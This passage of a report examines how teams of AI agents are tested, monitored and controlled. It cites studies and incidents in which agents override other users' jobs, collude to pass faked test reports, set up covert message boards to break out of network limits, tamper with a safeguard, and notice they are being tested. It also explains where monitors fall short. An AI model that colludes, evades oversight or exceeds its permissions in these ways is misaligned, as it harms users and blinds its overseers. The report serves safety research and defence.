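| A budget for running researchers' AI jobs | 30% of the best possible value | 64% | An extra agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 81% of the best possible value | 92% | Telling the agents which changes mattered most |
| A clinic's full calendar | 70.5% of urgent cases handled properly | 84.3% | Telling the agents not to put off urgent patients |
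| A group order or booking | Met one user's special request about half as often as the coordinator | | Software that made an agent read its messages before paying |

The teams did worse for different reasons. With the shared budget, many agents never acted, especially in larger teams. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but still offered urgent patients a later appointment or some other alternative. In the group orders, the special request almost always reached the agent that paid, but that agent had seen it before paying only 47 to 67% of the time.

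A fix that worked in one setting could fail in another. Putting one agent in charge helped in the budget setting, but letting only a lead agent pay for group orders did about as well as rerunning the failed orders (47.4% against 45.5% with Opus 5). Letting agents send messages raised the Opus 5 team's budget score from 7% to 30%. In the clinic setting, where agents could also share notes, the Opus 5 team scored 69.5% with messages and 81.0% without them.

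When agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra couldn't message each other in the clinic, some began to return empty replies. The harness retired any agent that did this five times in a row, so later calls to that agent went unanswered. At least 63 urgent patients called back and got no answer, and none of them had an appointment in time. No other model's team left a call unanswered in this arrangement. Testing the model, the harness or the clinic's procedures in other combinations would probably have missed this fault.

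In the budget setting, agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a developer who looked only at the total score could pick a prompt or a model that makes agents override other users.

Most of these failures are miscoordination, and the study compared composed teams with single agents, not with jointly trained teams. The coordinator in the clinic also ran without the extra instructions that helped the team, so it might have improved with them too. The results are better evidence about testing than about whether untrained teams are safer or harder to align. They give a developer little reason to trust a repair that worked for another team without testing it again on the new team.

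### Failure lists, scaling studies and open-ended probing

Researchers have tried to make testing more systematic by listing what can go wrong. *Why do multi-agent LLM systems fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) is an early example. Reid and colleagues sort failures by who can act on them. If one organisation runs every agent, it can test and change the whole team. If several organisations put their agents on a shared platform, each controls only its own part and they depend on agreed rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the interaction. The coding team belongs in the first group, so its owner can and should test the whole team. However, a list of failures doesn't show how likely each one is, and Reid and colleagues say current methods for evaluating multi-agent systems have gaps.

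Scaling studies systematically vary a team's design and measure the result. Paliskara and colleagues summarise one such study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), as finding that, across 260 controlled configurations, coordination lowered accuracy on tasks whose steps must be done in order. Developers could use the same method to test safety, but a finding about accuracy doesn't show whether a reviewer will approve faked tests.

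Agent teams can also be tested by open-ended probing. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers tried to break a small group of agents over two weeks in February 2026. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and extensive control over their own virtual machines. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. In one case, someone who didn't own an agent persuaded it to keep a secret, then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its email client and lost access to its mail. In another case, someone hid instructions in an online document, and an agent that followed them tried to shut down other agents and passed the document on.

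The main argument for this kind of testing is that nobody would have put most of these cases in a benchmark beforehand. But Shapira and colleagues say they aimed to show that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often they occur. They also gave untrusted people direct access to the agents, against the software makers' advice, so a careful developer should see fewer breaches.

Their account of setting up the agents closely resembles what the harder-to-align claim describes. They told an agent to "check your email and respond when appropriate", and it answered the same emails repeatedly. They then told it to devise its own way of tracking replies, and finally restricted it to unread messages. Getting this instruction right took them several days.

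### How much a prompt can do

Still, prompts can matter a great deal. The strongest example is the hundredfold drop in break-ins, mentioned earlier, when OpenAI ran its models with its products' prompts and harness. But those experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so it's unclear how much of the drop came from the prompt.

OpenAI's Astra system card reports an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute that better isolates the effect of the instructions' wording. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking tests in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. However, Astra often suspected that the environment was a simulation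 and might behave differently in a real one.

Prompts seem to help most when a model's training has left more to fix. In OpenAI's tests of office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused some unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of runs. A written policy on when to ask for confirmation reduced this to 8.0%. The same policy reduced the rate for Astra, a newer model, only from 3.4% to 3.0%. Since Astra did better without the policy than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it in these tests, developers may gain more from choosing a better-trained model than from writing a better prompt.

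All these tests used single agents, and a group gives a rare failure more chances to happen. If each agent breaks a rule with probability 0.004, as in the second condition of the institute's test, and the agents act independently, the probability that at least one of 100 does so is

$$1-(1-0.004)^{100} \approx 0.33$$

One agent was enough to start the main message board in July. But prompts have also improved whole teams. In *Worse Together*, adding three instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams in the clinic from 70.5% to 95.3%, and naming a safety lead helped the sepsis teams described earlier.

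The members of a composed team exist before the team does, so a developer can test the reviewer alone before connecting it to anything. The developer can also rewrite a prompt in minutes. The developers that Pan and colleagues interviewed preferred prompts to training partly for this reason, and partly because a new version of the underlying model can force them to repeat the training. The danger is that developers may also spend only minutes testing a new prompt before putting it into use.

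### Whether a jointly trained team is tested any better

Joint training requires a developer to run the whole team many times, while assembling a team from existing agents does not. If the developer keeps the records, there may be thousands of runs to examine before anyone uses the team. Joint training also fixes the team's members, so the developer doesn't face thousands of possible combinations.

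However, those runs were scored with the same grader used to train the team. If the grader accepts fake test reports, a high score doesn't show whether the reports are real, so someone has to check them separately. OpenAI had records of its models using improvised message channels in training, but measured the trend only after the July incident. A developer who trains a team on purpose could miss a bad habit in the same way, although OpenAI's models were not deliberately trained together.

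Each weight update also produces a slightly different team, so test results from halfway through training may not apply to the final version. Rearranging the members later can be worse, as it was when the agents in the jointly trained path-planning pair swapped roles.

*PROVE* tested its trained agents more thoroughly than most developers seem to test theirs, using reworded rules, different message limits and an untrained partner. None of those tests required joint training, so developers could also run them on a composed team. The claim that composed teams are tested badly is therefore mostly a criticism of current practice. Joint training makes some of the testing harder to skip, but developers still have to decide what to test for.

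### What a systematic test would need

The owner of the coding team could measure how often it lets a faked test report through by planting fake reports in some tickets and counting how many get through. The team should run in its real harness and keep its memory from earlier tickets, because collusion like that in the game with the missing logs takes more than one episode to appear.

The owner should also give the same tickets to the reviewer alone and to a single agent that does the whole job. If the reviewer catches the fakes when working alone but misses them in the team, replacing the reviewer may not help. The owner should record what each agent did as well as whether the ticket closed. The owner also needs to hold back some of the tickets while choosing prompts, or the chosen prompt may just be the one that suits the test.

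The number of runs depends on how rare a failure the owner wants to rule out. If the true failure rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 3,000 clean runs are needed for 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. When memory matters, each run has to be a whole series of tickets. With six tickets per series, that makes 18,000 tickets, and the owner would have to start again after any change that might affect the result.

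This could be expensive. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once each with an Opus 5 team took about 3.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), or roughly 46 million per run. At that rate, 3,000 runs would take about 138 billion. Some of their teams had dozens of agents, so three agents working on small tickets should cost much less. Testing for a failure that happens one time in twenty takes only about 60 clean runs, which many more developers could afford.

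Making tests realistic is harder. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, found that the model expressed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo therefore didn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of alignment. OpenAI partly avoided this problem by replaying 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each earlier conversation fixed, had Astra write the next turn, and looked for misconduct. Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, but the serious cases included realistic mistakes, such as changing a safeguard to release unreviewed code.

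A developer could adapt this method to a team by starting from a real ticket, at the point where the writer has just sent its report. The whole team would have to continue from there, with simulated tools and files that respond plausibly to every agent's actions. Replaying only the reviewer's next turn would take little compute, but it would miss the writer's response.

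## Monitoring a team while it runs

A team may handle real tickets differently from planted ones if its models detect signs of a test. Monitoring covers the real tickets. If monitoring worked well enough, a developer might not need to train good behaviour into a team at all, and it would matter less that composed teams are hard to retrain.

Someone who oversees a running team can do four things:

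| Action | In the coding team |
|---|---|
| Observe | Software keeps every message, file change and tool call, and a person or another model reads them |
| Block | The harness refuses to publish code that comes without a real test log |
| Pause | The owner halts all three agents until someone has looked at the ticket |
| Restrict | The writer loses permission to edit tests, or the agents can exchange messages only through a channel that keeps copies |

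None of these changes the weights, so the agents will be just as inclined to do tomorrow what the harness blocked today. When the first message board brought down the package store in July 2026, OpenAI removed the shared password from new jobs, blocked the routes the agents had exploited and limited the kinds of request they could make. Within about a day of restarting the tests, it had agents on the internet again and a new board. (In a team with a memory, a block can also affect later behaviour, because the agents may read about it in their notes.)

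Monitoring removes only a share of the harm, so the amount that remains still depends on the agents' dispositions. Suppose that on 1% of tickets the writer skips the work and the reviewer approves it unread, and that a monitor catches nine in ten of these cases. Over 1,000 tickets, one bad change gets through instead of ten. If a new version of the model raises that 1% to 10%, ten bad changes get past the same monitor.

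### One agent's record or the whole team's

A monitor can read each agent's record separately or read the team's records together. Some faults show up either way. For example, if the writer reports that the tests passed but never ran them, the monitor can catch this from the writer's tool calls alone.

Other faults appear only in the combined record. Suppose the writer needs realistic data to test the new download page, so it saves a file of real customer orders in a private folder. The planner, on a different ticket, gives the shop's delivery company access to that folder so that it can fetch shipping labels. The rules allow both steps, and the reviewer doesn't check either because neither changes any code. A monitor has to read both agents' records to see that an outside company can now open the customers' orders.

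Collusion can also be invisible in separate records. Suppose the writer skips the work on one ticket in ten and the reviewer approves one ticket in ten unread:

| Over 1,000 tickets | Writer skips the work | Reviewer approves unread | Both on the same ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two are unrelated | 100 | 100 | About 10 |
| The two share a private signal | 100 | 100 | Up to 100 |

Separate monitors would report the same two numbers in both cases, although the second case could give the shop ten times as many broken features. Matching the two records ticket by ticket reveals the difference, even if nobody works out what the signal was.

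Some monitors already look beyond single actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that follows an agent's whole run for signs that the agent is getting around the user's limits, and can pause the session and ask the user to review it. OpenAI added it after a long-running model failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-release tests had missed. The monitor would catch a violation that one agent spread over many steps, but it would miss a violation split between two agents unless it could read both runs.

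### The warnings OpenAI had before the breach

OpenAI's failure in July was partly a failure of detection, but its staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. Around May 26, one of its teams noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced this to a hacking test in which agents were using the package store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The store went down a week later. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders still didn't know about the board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19.

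Different people therefore had different parts of the record, and those who had seen the board didn't treat it as a reason to stop. More monitoring alone would not have fixed that.

Before the incident, OpenAI mostly monitored the reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, and did not monitor all of its training and test runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a staged monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every piece of text it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions, its reasoning and the order of events. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding something. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish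 within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring is compulsory for all reinforcement learning training and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. Its new plan addresses this with rules for who may stop a run and a list of triggers that includes unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs.

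A real case followed in September, when an agent found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot during a training task. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring software caught this within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later. But the agent kept running for two and a half hours, according to Stan's *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026).

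OpenAI has since made it much faster to stop a model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers everything from training to release, and its *Control Room* describes the switch, a central system connected to every research job that runs a model. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system fails. This works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a particular program.

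The July agents averaged roughly 600 messages and files an hour. At that rate, a group would send about 6 more in 35 seconds and about 1,500 in two and a half hours. If staff used all of both 30-minute allowances, though, the group would send about 600 before anyone pressed the switch, so most of the remaining delay is in noticing and deciding.

### Whether monitoring can take the place of training

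OpenAI's safeguards depend on how much a model can access. 日本時事新聞 reports that during research, when a model may not have finished its safety training, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Once employees use the model for real work and it can access the internet and the company's code, OpenAI relies more on alignment and automatic filters, while still monitoring the model. After release, the company relies on alignment, filters and investigations after the fact.

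So monitoring replaces training mostly while the agents are in a sealed environment. This is one company's judgement, not based on an experiment, but it makes sense. A mistake there that takes an hour to stop may waste only computing time. The coding team works on a live shop, where an hour is enough to expose every customer's orders.

Blocking can help where a pause would come too late. OpenAI's Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs extra permission before the action runs. In preliminary experiments on runs from the July incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But the reviewer could not have prevented the folder mistake from the sharing request alone, because it would also have needed to know what the writer had put in the folder.

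### Rules with penalties attached

Oversight can also change agents' incentives. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested this in a simulated Cournot market, where each seller chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises, so sellers can collude by holding back output.

Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10 to make. If two sellers compete, each makes 30 units, the price is 40 and each earns 900. If they agree to make 22.5 units each, the price rises to 55 and each earns 1,012.50. A written ban leaves the extra 112.50 in place. If someone detects the collusion with probability $d$ and imposes a fine $F$, colluding stops being worth more than competing when

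$$dF > 112.5$$

so a fine of 500 is enough if the overseer catches more than 22.5% of cases.

The study ran each of three arrangements 90 times, across six combinations of language models, some from different companies. The first had no rules beyond the market itself. The second included a ban on collusion in the prompt. The third had a public rulebook that set out what was allowed, the penalties for breaking the rules and the ways to return to good standing. Software outside the agents looked for evidence of coordination, applied the penalties and kept a log that nobody could alter.

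Severe collusion occurred in 45 runs (50%) with no rules and 5 runs (5.6%) with enforced rules. The average score on the study's collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written prohibition produced no reliable improvement.

This is some of the best evidence that people can make an untrained group behave better without changing any weights. In the earlier formula, enforcement lowers $p_0$, the probability of collusion when no process has favoured it. The evidence also fits Huang and colleagues' finding that agents often ignored warnings while collusion still benefited them. But penalties may work less well once a habit has formed. When Cahyono fined agents that had already learned to approve each other's work, and told them why, one model mostly stopped and two mostly continued.

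A market also suits this method because output and prices are numbers that software can check. The owner of the coding team could fine a reviewer for approving work without a test log, but a rule that detects careless reading of the log would be much harder to write.

### Who is in a position to intervene

Unlike retraining and white-box inspection, monitoring can be done without access to the weights. If the planner, writer and reviewer are closed models from three companies, their messages and tool calls still pass through the owner's harness, and the owner can pause all three. But the owner can't copy OpenAI's system, because its detectors use activations and companies often withhold a closed model's full reasoning from customers. OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning is therefore weak evidence of what an outside developer would catch.

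In their August 2026 guidance for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues base the choice of controls on who governs the agents, which is also how they sort failures. They advise an organisation to work out whether it runs every agent, shares a platform with others or operates on the open internet, where some controls depend on public infrastructure or collective action. It should then choose controls to match, decide whether to deploy the agents at all, and keep governing them afterwards. The guidance is an analytical framework and doesn't commit the government to anything.

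The coding team becomes harder to monitor once its planner starts negotiating with the delivery company's agent, because the owner can then read only one side of the record. Without the other company's help, the owner no longer has the combined view that would have exposed the shared folder. Reid and colleagues also list standards for identifying agents among the things such controls need but still lack.

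### Volume and shared blind spots

Reid and colleagues warn that oversight can saturate, meaning events arrive faster than people can intervene. In the first three hours of the main July message board, a person reading along would have had about nine seconds per message. People therefore have to leave most of the reading to models.

That costs money. OpenAI puts the cost of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors, with wide variation between jobs. For a team, the bill also depends on how the monitor reads. Reading 100 messages once each takes 100 readings, but a monitor that rereads the whole record after every new message needs

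$$1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = 5{,}050$$

Monitoring takes less compute if lightweight detectors run first and more intensive investigators run only when something looks wrong. But if the detectors check one agent at a time, they may miss a fault that exists only in the agents' combined behavior, so the investigators would never look at it.

A monitor from the same model family as the agents may also miss the same things they do. Suppose the reviewer and the monitor each overlook one faked report in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, one fake in a hundred gets past both. If the monitor is a copy of the reviewer and overlooks exactly the same fakes, one in ten still gets through. Real monitors will fall somewhere in between, since a different prompt and a wider view of the record should help them catch some of the fakes the reviewer misses.

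A monitor from another company should share fewer blind spots, although models from different companies can also be surprisingly alike. It may be safer to combine a model with other kinds of checks, such as a program that confirms the test log exists or a firewall that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. OpenAI similarly concluded from July's events that each security goal needs several independent controls, so that agents would have to defeat all of them at once.

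### Readable messages and the safety claim

Almost all of this monitoring depends on agents writing things that people and other models can understand. OpenAI now measures how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before release. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. But Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has cautioned that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

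Composed teams may be easier to monitor than jointly trained ones. Joint training can reward private shorthand, but models that have never trained together start with only ordinary language and common file formats, and no gradient rewards them for moving away from these. Even with fixed weights, the July agents developed a structured system for sorting and addressing their messages within days, but investigators could still follow it.

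The safety claim was only that bad behaviour is less likely to arise in composed teams. If the advantage is real, readable messages would also make bad behaviour less likely to go unnoticed, which is one of the two respects in which these teams should do worse under the opposing claim. In the first invented example, the composed team's probability of lasting harm was $0.02 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.006$, the same as the jointly trained team's. If readable messages cut the chance of a fault going unnoticed from 0.6 to 0.3, the composed team's probability falls to 0.003, half that of the jointly trained team.

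This advantage is easy to lose, however. An agent that was trained as a subagent under tight limits on text may already use shorthand when it joins the team, and a search over prompts can also favour terse messages. A developer who trains a team jointly could also reward messages that outsiders understand, which might make that team easier to read than one never trained together. Readable messages also do little against faults like the one with the shared folder, where every message was clear but none mentioned the problem.
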